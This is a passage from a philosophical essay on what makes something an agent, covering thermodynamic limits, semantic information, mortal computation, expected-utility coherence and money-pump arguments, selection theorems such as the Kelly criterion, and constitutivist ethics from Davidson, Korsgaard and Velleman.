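Even if both premises are true, some materials may still be unsuitable. A table can be made of oak or steel, but not of smoke. Functionalists can accept that some materials can't support the organisation an agent needs, while denying that the material makes any further difference.

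### The energy cost of erasing information

Physics limits every agent that has to reuse its memory. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 releases heat of at least

$$E_{\min}=k_BT\ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. Erasing the bit turns two possible states of the memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy must then rise by at least as much elsewhere.

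A thermostat that erases one such bit every minute must release at least $1.5\times10^{-15}$ joules a year. Lifting a grain of sand by a millimetre takes many thousands of times as much energy. But an agent that runs indefinitely on a finite memory has to keep erasing information, so it still needs a supply of energy and somewhere to get rid of heat.

This supports the claim that every agent needs some substrate. It doesn't favour one substrate over another, because the formula includes the temperature but nothing about the material. Landauer's principle also sets no minimum for computing steps that can be undone, because they erase no information.

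Someone who thinks the material matters could reply that real devices use far more energy than the minimum, and that some use much more than others. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, report that moving data between a separate memory chip and a processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing the arithmetic. An animal with a brain that wasteful might starve. But engineers can avoid much of this energy use by computing inside the memory, which changes the chip's design and may not require a different material. And if the animal would starve here but survive where food was plentiful, the problem is that its brain uses too much energy for its surroundings, not that it is incapable of agency.

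### Information that an agent needs to survive

A different objection is that functionalists leave out what information means to the system that has it. A bird that forgets where it hid its food may die, but a notebook with the same locations in it is no worse off if someone tears out the page. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn this difference into a measurement. They count information about the surroundings as meaningful, or semantic, if a system needs it to go on existing. Their procedure is as follows:

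1. Choose a system, its environment, a length of time, and the probabilities of their starting states.
2. Let the two interact for that time, then measure the system's viability, or how well it has persisted. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of its state, which is high when the system is very likely to be in one of a few states.
3. Start again with the correlations scrambled. The system's possible states keep their probabilities, and so do the environment's, but neither now gives any information about the other.
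4. Subtract the second viability from the first. The difference is the value of the information.

If $p(x_0,y_0)$ is the probability that the system starts in state $x_0$ and the environment in $y_0$, scrambling replaces it with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. The value of the information is then

$$\Delta V=S_{\text{scrambled}}-S_{\text{actual}},$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the system's state at the end.

Moving food-hoarding birds to unfamiliar parts of a forest makes them more likely to starve, so the value of their information is high. For rocks, that value is close to zero, because swapping them between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year.

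Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle and knows which location contains food. Since the five are equally likely, it has $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits of information. It can eat any food that is at most one location away, so it doesn't need to know which of the middle three contains the food. It only needs to know whether to go left, go right or stay near the middle, and these have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That takes

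$$2\times\tfrac15\log_2 5+\tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53\approx 1.37\text{ bits}.$$

Scrambling the rest does not reduce the agent's viability, but scrambling everything lowers it by about 22.1 bits, because without food the agent usually ends up in a high-entropy state that represents death.

An agent can gain far more energy from meaningful information than processing that information requires. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and an agent has time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit gains the agent an extra half a million joules on average, vastly more than Landauer's minimum energy for that one bit.

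Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. To test a bacterium, they would scramble the information that reaches it at each step, and it would find less food because it has to keep sensing sugar as it swims. If we did the same to a thermostat, the room would get too hot or too cold, but the thermostat would last about as long as before. The result might differ if householders threw out thermostats that heated at the wrong times. Accurate readings would then help a thermostat last longer, even though it did nothing to maintain itself.

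A system doesn't have to be made of living matter to have semantic information. A robot that had to find a charging point to keep working could have it too. The agent in the row of locations is a computer model, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method assigns it 1.37 bits of semantic information, even though the computer survives whether or not the agent finds food. Someone who thinks agency requires a real risk of destruction needs a further argument that simulated death is not enough.

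Using entropy to measure survival also has a problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived. They let the scientist choose another measure of viability, but then the result depends partly on that choice. At most, their work supports the claim that an agent must be able to stop existing. A functionalist can accept this, because whether a system's survival depends on the information it has is a fact about its organisation.

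### Programs that die with their hardware

A conventional computer program can move to another machine because both machines can carry out the same basic instructions. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a kind of learning whose results can't be moved this way. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, explains that such a system exploits unknown irregularities in one particular piece of hardware. What it learns is useless on any other piece, so Hinton calls the computation mortal.

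Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too high, and the thermostat learns by trial and error to switch at a reading of 22 to keep the room at 20. If we copy this setting into a thermostat with an accurate sensor, the room will be two degrees too warm. Similarly, the bakery's recipes would work in any kitchen, but what its bakers have learned about the hot corner of their oven applies only to that oven.

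Kleiner distinguishes two ways to understand mortal computation. On the first, it is ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows. Someone who measured the sensor's error could then correct for it and transfer the setting. Measuring millions of irregular parts might be hopeless in practice, but the only obstacle would be not knowing enough about them. On the second, mortal computation goes beyond what ordinary computation allows. This would be a more serious problem for functionalists who think that the right program is enough, but Kleiner says that nobody has yet given a constructive definition of such computation.

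Kleiner nevertheless argues that functionalism implies that consciousness is a mortal computation. Suppose that all conscious beings carry out some computation. Some conscious animals can't be programmed, because they can't carry out a processor's basic instructions. Kleiner assumes that anything that carries out a program must be able to carry out that program's instructions, so the computation that all conscious beings share isn't a program. The same argument would apply to agency.

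The metal strip in a thermostat seems to be a counterexample to Kleiner's assumption. It follows the rule "heat when cold", which is also a one-line program, but it can't run a processor's instructions. Kleiner could reply that the strip and the program produce the same results by different computations. But if we distinguish computations that finely, it is less plausible that all conscious beings, or all agents, share a single computation. Kleiner also allows that ordinary programs might be able to realise mortal computations.

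Ororbia and Friston develop Hinton's idea into a definition of a mortal computer. It has to meet five conditions:

- It has a physical boundary, which they describe as a Markov blanket, and an internal structure that models its surroundings.
- It has characteristic states that it must stay in to persist.
- It regulates itself to stay in those states, as an animal regulates its temperature.
- It infers what is happening, learns, and changes its own structure, in each case by reducing free energy.
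- Its designers develop the program and the hardware together.

They argue that such machines would save energy, and that intelligent behaviour is closely connected to the struggle to persist. They think artificial general intelligence may require machines of this kind. Saving energy is a reason to build mortal computers, but it doesn't show that only mortal computers can be agents. If every agent had to be a mortal computer, it would be doubtful whether the company is an agent, since it can outlast any particular building, computer or employee.

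Ororbia and Friston also say that a mortal computer, though it can't leave its hardware, doesn't have to be made of any particular material. One of their examples is the homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. When its variables left their permitted range, it changed its switch settings until the variables were back in range, and it could adapt to some physical damage. Another example is a swarm of tiny robots made of frog cells.

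### Adaptation at every layer

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) describes organisms and computers as stacks of layers and argues that organisms have an advantage because they can adapt at more layers. In an organism, cells make up organs and organs make up the whole, and every layer can adapt. In a typical computer, engineers fix the processor's instructions, and only the software above them changes.

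Bennett's theorem concerns how much freedom one layer leaves to the next. Each layer has a finite vocabulary of conditions, such as "the heater is on". Bennett uses "policy" for a set of conditions that a layer fixes, not for a rule that gives an action for every history. A completion of a policy is any consistent set of conditions that includes it, and the policy's weakness is its number of completions. The next layer's vocabulary has one condition for each distinct situation that these completions describe.

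Bennett calls his theorem the Law of the Stack. He states it in terms of utility, which he defines as the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Adding that number back gives a simpler form:

$$w_{i+1}\le 2^{w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weakness of the policy that layer $i$ follows, and $w_{i+1}$ is the greatest weakness that a correct policy at the next layer can have. The proof is by counting. The next layer's vocabulary has at most $w_i$ conditions, so it has at most $2^{w_i}$ subsets, and every completion of a policy at that layer is one of those subsets.

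Suppose a lower layer can turn on a heater, a fan and a light independently, and its vocabulary is "heater on", "fan on" and "light on". The policy "heater on" has four completions, because the layer can add the fan, the light, both or neither. The limit for the next layer is therefore $2^4=16$. The policy "heater on and fan on" has only two completions, so the limit falls to $2^2=4$.

The theorem assumes that the higher layer can express only what the lower layer's policy leaves open, and that each layer has a correct policy. To connect weakness with adaptability, Bennett also relies on the premise that if two policies fit past experience equally well, the weaker one is more likely to be right about new cases. He cites earlier proofs of this, and experiments in which a system that preferred weak policies did 110–500% better than one that preferred simple policies.

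A higher limit doesn't guarantee that the next layer will adapt well, and the limit may be too high to matter. A lower policy with 100 completions allows a weakness of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, at the next layer. Some of this apparent freedom is repetition. In the heater example, the 16 sets of conditions describe only five different situations, including the one in which nothing is specified.

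A layer can be fixed without being restrictive. A processor's instruction set may never change, yet it allows an enormous variety of programs. Bennett compares a fixed layer to a window that can't move to give a better view of the problem. Being fixed is a plausible disadvantage, but this doesn't follow from the inequality, which limits how restrictive a lower layer can be, not how rarely it changes. Bennett proposes experiments that vary which layers can adapt and measure the effects.

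Bennett also applies the theory to organisations. A bakery whose head office fixes every recipe can't easily respond when one district's tastes change. If the rules are so strict that no shared policy satisfies every part of an organisation, the parts may start to pursue their own goals, which he compares to cancer.

Bennett's argument favours substrates that can adapt, but they don't have to be alive. Engineers already make chips with reconfigurable circuits, and he also mentions self-assembling networks of nanoparticles. A functionalist can accept this, since which layers adapt is part of a system's organisation. The theorem also concerns how well a system can adapt, so a thermostat with fixed wiring could be a poor learner and still be an agent.

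## Does a theory of agency describe or prescribe?

There was only a 30% chance that the new district would like the bakery's bread, so not opening a second shop had the highest expected utility. If the owners open one anyway, what we should conclude depends on how we read the expected utility formula.

- If it is advice, the owners made a mistake.
- If it is a prediction, it was wrong about the owners.
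- If it defines what the owners want, we must have had their utilities wrong. Assuming that failure is worth −20 to them and staying is worth 5, success must be worth at least 63.3 and not 50, because 0.3 × 63.3 − 0.7 × 20 = 5.

Bacteria can't take advice, so for them the formula can only be a prediction or a definition. For people, companies and AI systems, it can also be advice, and it is easy to switch between these readings without noticing. For example, a well-known argument starts from what would be foolish for an agent to do and ends with the prediction that capable agents will maximise expected utility.

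### What a representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function $u$ such that, for all gambles $X$ and $Y$,

$$X\succeq Y\iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)]\ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)].$$

Here $X\succeq Y$ means the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$. This is a representation theorem, because it shows when we can represent preferences by numbers.

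We can find the numbers by asking the agent about gambles. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If the bakery's owners are indifferent between staying with one shop and opening a second with a 36% chance of success, staying has a utility of 0.36. Continuity guarantees that this probability exists, and independence lets us replace the outcome with the matching gamble wherever it occurs.

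The numbers summarise preferences that the agent already has. The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates these numbers or that anything inside it corresponds to them. It also makes "maximise expected utility" odd advice. An agent that satisfies the axioms already maximises expected utility whenever it acts on its preferences, and if an agent violates them, there is no utility function whose expected value represents its preferences. The useful advice would be to satisfy the axioms, but the theorem gives no reason to do that.

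### Paying to go round in a circle

Philosophers try to supply the reason with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. For example, a traveller might prefer San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and be willing to pay $50 for each move. Starting in San Francisco, the traveller makes all three moves and ends up back there with $150 less. After ten rounds, the loss is $1,500. No utility function over the three cities fits these preferences, since San Francisco would need a higher utility than itself.

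This pump works only if the traveller is short-sighted. Suppose it knows that it will get each offer once, and that the offers stop when it refuses one. It can predict that if it reaches Berkeley, it will pay to go on to San Francisco. In San Jose, it is therefore choosing between staying there and ending up in San Francisco, and it prefers San Jose. So it pays $50 to get to San Jose and stays there.

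A convincing money pump has to work on an agent that knows all the trades in advance. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), claims to have compelling pumps of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, though not for continuity. He concludes that rationality requires satisfying those first three axioms.

### Must a capable agent have complete preferences?

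Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that AI safety researchers draw a different conclusion from money pumps. They predict that sufficiently advanced agents *will* satisfy the axioms. Their argument has two premises:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some alternative in one respect it cares about and better in none.
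2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore we will be able to represent them as expected utility maximisers.

Many writers have cited "coherence theorems" in support of the first premise. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments are about sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

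Thornley cares most about completeness because he thinks an agent can lack it and still avoid sure losses. A collector might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A trader can try to exploit this gap. He offers the collector the album for her egg. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album plus one dollar. She may accept that too, which would leave her a dollar worse off than if she had kept the egg.

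But her preferences don't force her to accept. Thornley suggests that she follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg, so she won't take the egg minus a dollar, and she keeps the album.

The policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down $A$ and now has to choose between $B$ and $C$. She would not have turned down $A$ if both were worse than it, so at least one is not. If $B$ is worse than $A$, the policy tells her to take $C$. This cannot go against her preferences, because if she preferred $B$ to $C$, then by transitivity $C$ would also be worse than $A$.

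Following this policy is different from preferring the album to the cheaper egg, although the two look the same in this series of trades. If nobody had offered her the egg at its full value, she might have taken the cheaper egg over the album. Once she has also given up the egg for the album, no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits both choosing the album in one case and choosing the cheaper egg in the other.

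Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences either. This is a strong objection to the argument from sure losses, but it doesn't show that capable agents will have gaps. They might close them for some other reason, such as the gains that Wentworth's pizza-eaters could make by signing a contract.

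### Utilities over whole histories

We could still describe the collector with a utility function if we let the function depend on her whole history of trades. But such a function can describe any behaviour, because we can give a utility of 1 to the histories in which an agent does exactly what it does and 0 to all others. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues on these grounds, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, that the coherence argument's conclusion is empty. Showing that an agent maximises some utility function therefore doesn't show that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

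In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) largely agrees with Shah. He notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas the prediction about capable agents concerns what they do over time. To connect the two, we have to decide what utilities apply to, and Ngo considers two options.

If they apply to whole histories of the world, the traveller has done nothing incoherent, because it may like going round in a circle.

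If preferences apply to the state of the world at each moment, the circle looks like a waste. But limiting preferences in this way rules out some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened, since records may be lost or false. Ngo also mentions a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

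The argument is still weak if utilities are restricted to momentary states, because the traveller never returns to quite the same state. It is older and has new memories. We ignore such differences when we call the trip circular, but no axiom prevents an agent from caring about them a great deal. Ngo would rather give up formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but still stands by the main argument.

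*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, though one weaker than proof. Such a connection seems plausible for an agent that already cares about something money can buy. If the traveller would rather spend its $150 on something else, it has a reason to get rid of its circular preferences.

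Another reply is to limit what utilities can depend on. Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers a world without chance in which only the state at some final time has value. Coherence then rules out some behaviour. Suppose the traveller has one move left and can finish in San Francisco or San Jose. It picks San Francisco if it starts from Berkeley, but San Jose if it starts from Oakland. A utility function over final cities can fit both choices only if it gives the two cities equal utility.

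The argument depends on this limit, which excludes the author who wants readers every year. Shah and Ngo are right that the axioms can't justify such a limit. A defender of the prediction needs some further reason to expect agents to care about particular outcomes, and that reason might come from the process that produced the agents.

### Ideal agents and existing agents

*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (MacDermott, 2023) divides research on the foundations of agency into two branches. Normative researchers want to know how to build an ideal agent in principle. MacDermott sums up their work as the search for an embedded AIXI, and includes decision theory and logical induction in it. Descriptive researchers want to understand the agents that already exist. At their most ambitious, they hope to infer a system's goals and its model of the world from a physical description, such as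 a cellular model of a squirrel. Critch's boundaries and Kenton and colleagues' causal experiments belong to the descriptive branch.

MacDermott matches Demski and Garrabrant's four problems with problems for people who study agents:

| Problem for an agent or its designer | Problem for someone describing agents |
|---|---|
| Which implications of its choices should it consider? | What counts as an action or an observation? |
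| How can it model a world bigger than itself? | What components do agents have, and how do they work? |
| How can it make sure its successors share its goals? | How far do goals pass from an agent to its successors? |
| What if its parts have aims of their own? | When do several agents make up a larger one? |
| (no counterpart) | Which parts of the world contain agents, and how close are they to the ideal? |

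The two branches also need different kinds of proof. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, Wentworth explains that a designer needs only one design with the desired properties, even if most agents lack them. Someone describing agents has to show that *every* system with certain realistic properties must take a particular form. For example, logical induction is a major advance for designers, but cats and bacteria probably don't contain logical inductors.

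MacDermott doubts that a full description of all agents would include the ideal one and so make the descriptive project a harder version of the normative one. Designing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, and one could attempt the summary without knowing the rules of chess.

### Selection as a bridge

Selection theorems connect the two branches. Such a theorem shows what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, AI training or competition for profit will favour in a broad class of environments (Wentworth, 2021, *Selection Theorems*). A money pump is supposed to show that an agent with circular preferences *should* change them because it loses money, while the matching selection theorem would show that such agents become rare for the same reason.

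Suppose the traveller is a delivery firm that sends an empty van round the three cities every day. It spends $150 a day more than its rivals, so it will tend to go out of business first. This is true even if the owner loves the circular route, because survival in the market depends only on money. If tourists pay for seats in the van, the same route may be profitable. The selection process therefore determines which outcomes matter, a question the axioms left open.

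### Betting to survive

The clearest example is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins each bet with probability 0.6. If it stakes a fraction $f$ of its money each time, a win multiplies its money by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Over many bets it wins about 60% of the time, so the logarithm of its money grows by an average of

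$$g(f)=0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. To find the best stake, we set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{0.6}{1+f}-\frac{0.4}{1-f}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=0.2.$$

A gambler that wants the highest *expected* amount of money should do something very different. Each bet multiplies its expected money by $1+0.2f$, which is highest when it stakes everything. Here is what happens to $100 over 100 bets:

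| Stake each time | Expected money | Median money (60 wins) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

The gambler will almost certainly end with nothing. The $8.3 billion average comes entirely from a chance of less than one in $10^{22}$ of winning every bet and ending with about $10^{32}$ dollars. Even a gambler that stakes 40% usually loses money, although every bet is in its favour.

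Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, traces logarithmic utility to Daniel Bernoulli in about 1730, but credits J. L. Kelly (1956) and Leo Breiman (1960, 1961) with the results that distinguish it from other utility functions. Under suitable conditions, a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of their money at every bet achieves the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1.

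As advice, the Kelly criterion is controversial. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* stresses the risk of ruin for anyone who bets everything. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* replies that the criterion is right for someone whose utility is the logarithm of money. It acknowledges that maximising the median, or any other fixed quantile, also leads to the criterion, while maximising the mean does not. If a gambler's utility is proportional to money, expected utility theory prescribes betting everything, however likely the gambler is to end with nothing.

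As a selection theorem, the criterion avoids this dispute. Wentworth (2021), in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, observes that it shows only that selection favours agents that maximise the logarithm of money, and gives no philosophical reason why anyone should want to. After enough rounds, gamblers that bet everything will be almost extinct, even though that was the right bet for their utility functions.

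The Kelly criterion predicts people's behavior less well before selection has had time to act. The online article *Kelly criterion* describes a coin-betting experiment in which 18 of the 61 participants bet everything on a single toss, and 28% of all participants went bust.

### What selection has to assume

How long selection takes depends on the size of the population. Suppose 1,000 gamblers start with $100 each and stake everything every round, while another 1,000 start with the same amount and stake 20%. Each gambler bets on a separate coin. After ten rounds, about six of the reckless gamblers are left, with $102,400 each. Together they have about $619,000, compared with $148,000 for all the cautious gamblers. A few rounds later, the last reckless gambler is probably broke. But if the game stopped at ten rounds, or if new reckless gamblers always replaced the old ones, reckless gamblers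 would hold most of the money.

Wentworth adds that the better strategy has to be available and the selection process has to be able to find it. He also notes that most coherence theorems need something like money, so that every gain and loss is in one currency, and that many assume agents have no internal state that affects what they will accept. These conditions fit financial markets best, but even a market as a whole violates the internal-state condition, which led Wentworth to propose his committees.

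A selection theorem about behaviour also leaves open what is inside the agent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, tries to go further by proving that agents which do well on certain tasks must have a predictive model of their world. He reduces prediction to bets. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two opposite bets, one of which wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$. If it picks the wrong one with probability $w$, its regret, meaning the share of the best possible success rate that it misses, is

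$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

To perform well, an agent only has to make the distinctions that affect its score. If the better bet wins 90% of the time, $m$ is 0.4 and the regret is about $0.89w$, so an agent with a regret of at most 0.05 can pick the wrong bet at most 5.6% of the time. But if the better bet wins 51% of the time, an agent that always picks the wrong one has a regret of only about 0.04.

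Many such bets together reveal a model. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70% of the time, independently of one another. For each number $k$ from 0 to 10, the robot bets on whether ten attempts will bring more than $k$ successes or at most $k$, and then makes the attempts. A perfect bettor switches from "more than" to "at most" between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, and Nayebi's formula turns this into an estimated success rate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the estimate is 0.695. He proves that agents with low average regret must contain approximately this information, even if they choose partly at random. When agents can't see the whole state of the world, they also need memory that works somewhat like beliefs.

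The estimate comes from the robot's choices, so a lookup table like Block's would also pass. "Model" here means information about the world that the agent's policy contains, not necessarily a separate part that the agent consults. Nayebi also stresses that different tasks select for different structures, and that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

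Selection acts very differently on the three test cases. Buyers prefer accurate thermostats, but a thermostat's task is so simple that a fixed rule is enough, so selecting for accuracy need not produce a model of the house. A bacterium has to compare the current sugar level with the level a moment ago, so selection can favour a short memory without favouring anything like a plan. Companies face more varied tasks, but there are far fewer of them than bacteria, and their markets may change before differences in long-run growth decide which companies survive. A bakery that borrows heavily to open new shops may outgrow its careful rivals for years, but that is poor evidence that it is betting well.

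## Norms that bind whoever acts

A gambler who ignores the Kelly criterion may go broke but is still an agent. Some philosophers think there are other standards that no agent can opt out of, because nothing counts as an agent unless they apply to it. On this view, saying that something acts implies that it ought to act in certain ways.

### Davidson on charity

Davidson came to a view of this kind by asking how we work out what other people believe. In one of his examples, two people watch a ketch sail past, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The speaker may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. We work out what he means by assuming he is right about most of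 what he sees. This assumption is the principle of charity.

Davidson's argument that we can't do without it runs roughly as follows:

1. What a belief is about depends on the beliefs that go with it. Someone who believes that a yawl is passing must also believe that yawls float, that boats have masts and much else.
2. If most of those other beliefs were false or contradicted one another, nothing would make the first belief a belief about yawls.
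3. Desires are similar. We can explain why a woman bought a boat by her desire to sail only if she mostly does what she thinks will get her what she wants.
4. Therefore we can't attribute beliefs and desires to a creature without finding it largely rational.

For Davidson, an agent has to be largely rational, whoever interprets it. He thought there are no facts about a creature's beliefs beyond what a fully informed interpreter could discover, so a creature too irrational to interpret has no beliefs at all. One could instead hold that the norms bind only the interpreter, as when a codebreaker has to assume that a message makes sense but this doesn't require the message to make sense.

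But a condition of agency doesn't by itself create an obligation. Davidson's argument shows that nobody can be irrational about everything. It doesn't show that Ainslie's dieter did anything wrong when she ate ice cream at midnight, since she is still rational enough for others to interpret. Constitutivists try to derive obligations from such conditions. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes constitutivism as a family of views whose proponents hope to ground normativity in the standards, motives or aims that are constitutive of action and agency.

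### Korsgaard: making oneself an agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard begins with a difference between people and other animals. According to Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, an animal perceives some things as to be eaten and others as to be avoided, and its perceptions tell it what to do. A human being is also aware that a perception or desire is inclining her to act, so she can ask whether to go along with it. Korsgaard calls this gap "reflective distance". Her book *Self-Constitution*, also from 2009, contains the main argument:

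1. An action comes from the person as a whole. A twitch comes from a muscle and a slip comes from the ice, but walking comes from the walker.
2. When a person's desires conflict, she doesn't just watch to see which one wins. She chooses, so she must be something over and above the desires she chooses between.
3. What makes the choice hers is a principle that she regards as expressing herself.
4. This principle must be general. If she willed each action for a single case, with no implications for any other, she could identify only with the impulse of the moment. She would then be a "mere heap" of impulses.
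5. So anyone who acts must act on reasons that she would accept in every relevantly similar case. Korsgaard takes this to be Kant's categorical imperative.
6. Nobody can avoid acting, because choosing not to act is also a choice. The categorical imperative therefore binds everyone.

Korsgaard doesn't think that a person exists first and adopts principles later. By acting on principles, the person makes herself into an agent.

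*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of the book, questions the third and fourth steps. It borrows a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption but then finds she can't sign the papers. She sides with her desire to keep the child, and this seems to express who she is as fully as any principle could. She need not want other mothers to do the same, or want to do it again herself. Korsgaard could reply that the mother might step back from this desire and see it as just another force within her, but the mother could step back from a principle in the same way.

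Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't yet lead to morality. Suppose two people want the same object, and each thinks anyone in this position has a reason to shoot the other. Their reasons are general, but they are still at war. Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons must be public, meaning that one person's reasons have force for others too. Otherwise, she thinks, a person could not even be united with her own future self.

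Korsgaard uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract to give the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself because he treats his future reasons as mere obstacles.

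The review replies that private reasons would work just as well. Suppose the nobleman believes that every nobleman has a reason to give his land to his *own* serfs. This gives nobody else a reason to help, but it implies that his older self would be wrong to keep the land. He can therefore hold his older self to his present standard without accepting that reasons are public.

### Velleman: acting so as to make sense

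The philosopher David Velleman sees a problem with the standard theory of action, on which an agent's beliefs and desires cause what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an agent can always disown the attitudes that move her, so their causing an action doesn't amount to *her* taking part in it. He proposes a motive she can't disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that this desire can't be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do. Velleman can answer that the desire only has to play the agent's role, by adding its force to the better-supported motive.

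Elsewhere, Velleman describes what this motive aims at as intelligibility. He imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why. She stops, and doesn't go on until she knows what she is doing. His argument is roughly this:

1. Belief aims at truth. A state that didn't respond at all to signs of truth would be a wish or a fantasy, not a belief.
2. Action also has an aim, which distinguishes it from mere movement. A person who acts is trying to do something that makes sense to her.
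3. A reason for a belief is something that indicates that the belief is true. So a reason for an action is something in the light of which doing it would make sense.
4. Therefore whoever acts is under a standard of intelligibility.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because people rarely seem to be thinking about whether they make sense. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, notes that Velleman's writings up to 2004 present the aim as operating below the level of the person. It might then resemble keeping one's balance, which people do without noticing until they stumble. This is a possible defence, but it makes the premise a psychological claim that evidence could refute.

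Velleman's conclusion is weaker than Korsgaard's. He thinks that trying to make sense to ourselves and one another tends to favour moral ways of living, but a cruel man's actions may make excellent sense to him.

### How can anyone act badly?

If conforming to a principle is what makes something an action, it seems that nobody could act and violate the principle. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house has to provide shelter, but one with a leaking roof is still a house, even though it shelters people badly. It stops being a house only when it gives no shelter at all. In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) requires a thing to meet its constitutive standard "at least to some extent". A bad action is a defective one, which fails to unify the person who does it.

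This works only if conforming to the categorical imperative comes in degrees. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* casts doubt on this, because in Korsgaard's argument a person either has a general principle or is a heap of impulses. Korsgaard moves from whether a person has a principle to how well it unifies them, but according to the review, she gives no argument that action also requires this second kind of unity.

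Korsgaard's own example shows the difficulty. Jeremy, a student, sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window draws him in, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who takes him to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, so he goes home without his beer, in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks that Jeremy is disunified because each impulse undercuts the last. But he follows one general principle all evening, to do whatever he most wants at the time. A virtuous person could have had the same evening, if the book was a present for his father and the friend was someone he loved. Korsgaard also ranks the tyrant as less unified than Jeremy, even though the tyrant lets nothing distract him from a single goal.

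Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, adds that evil often takes careful planning by people who seem thoroughly unified. She also finds a conflict in Korsgaard's position. Korsgaard explains bad action by saying that a person can govern herself by a bad law, such as a principle of always seeking honour. But Korsgaard's case for morality depends on equating self-government with following the categorical imperative, which would rule out governing oneself by a bad law.

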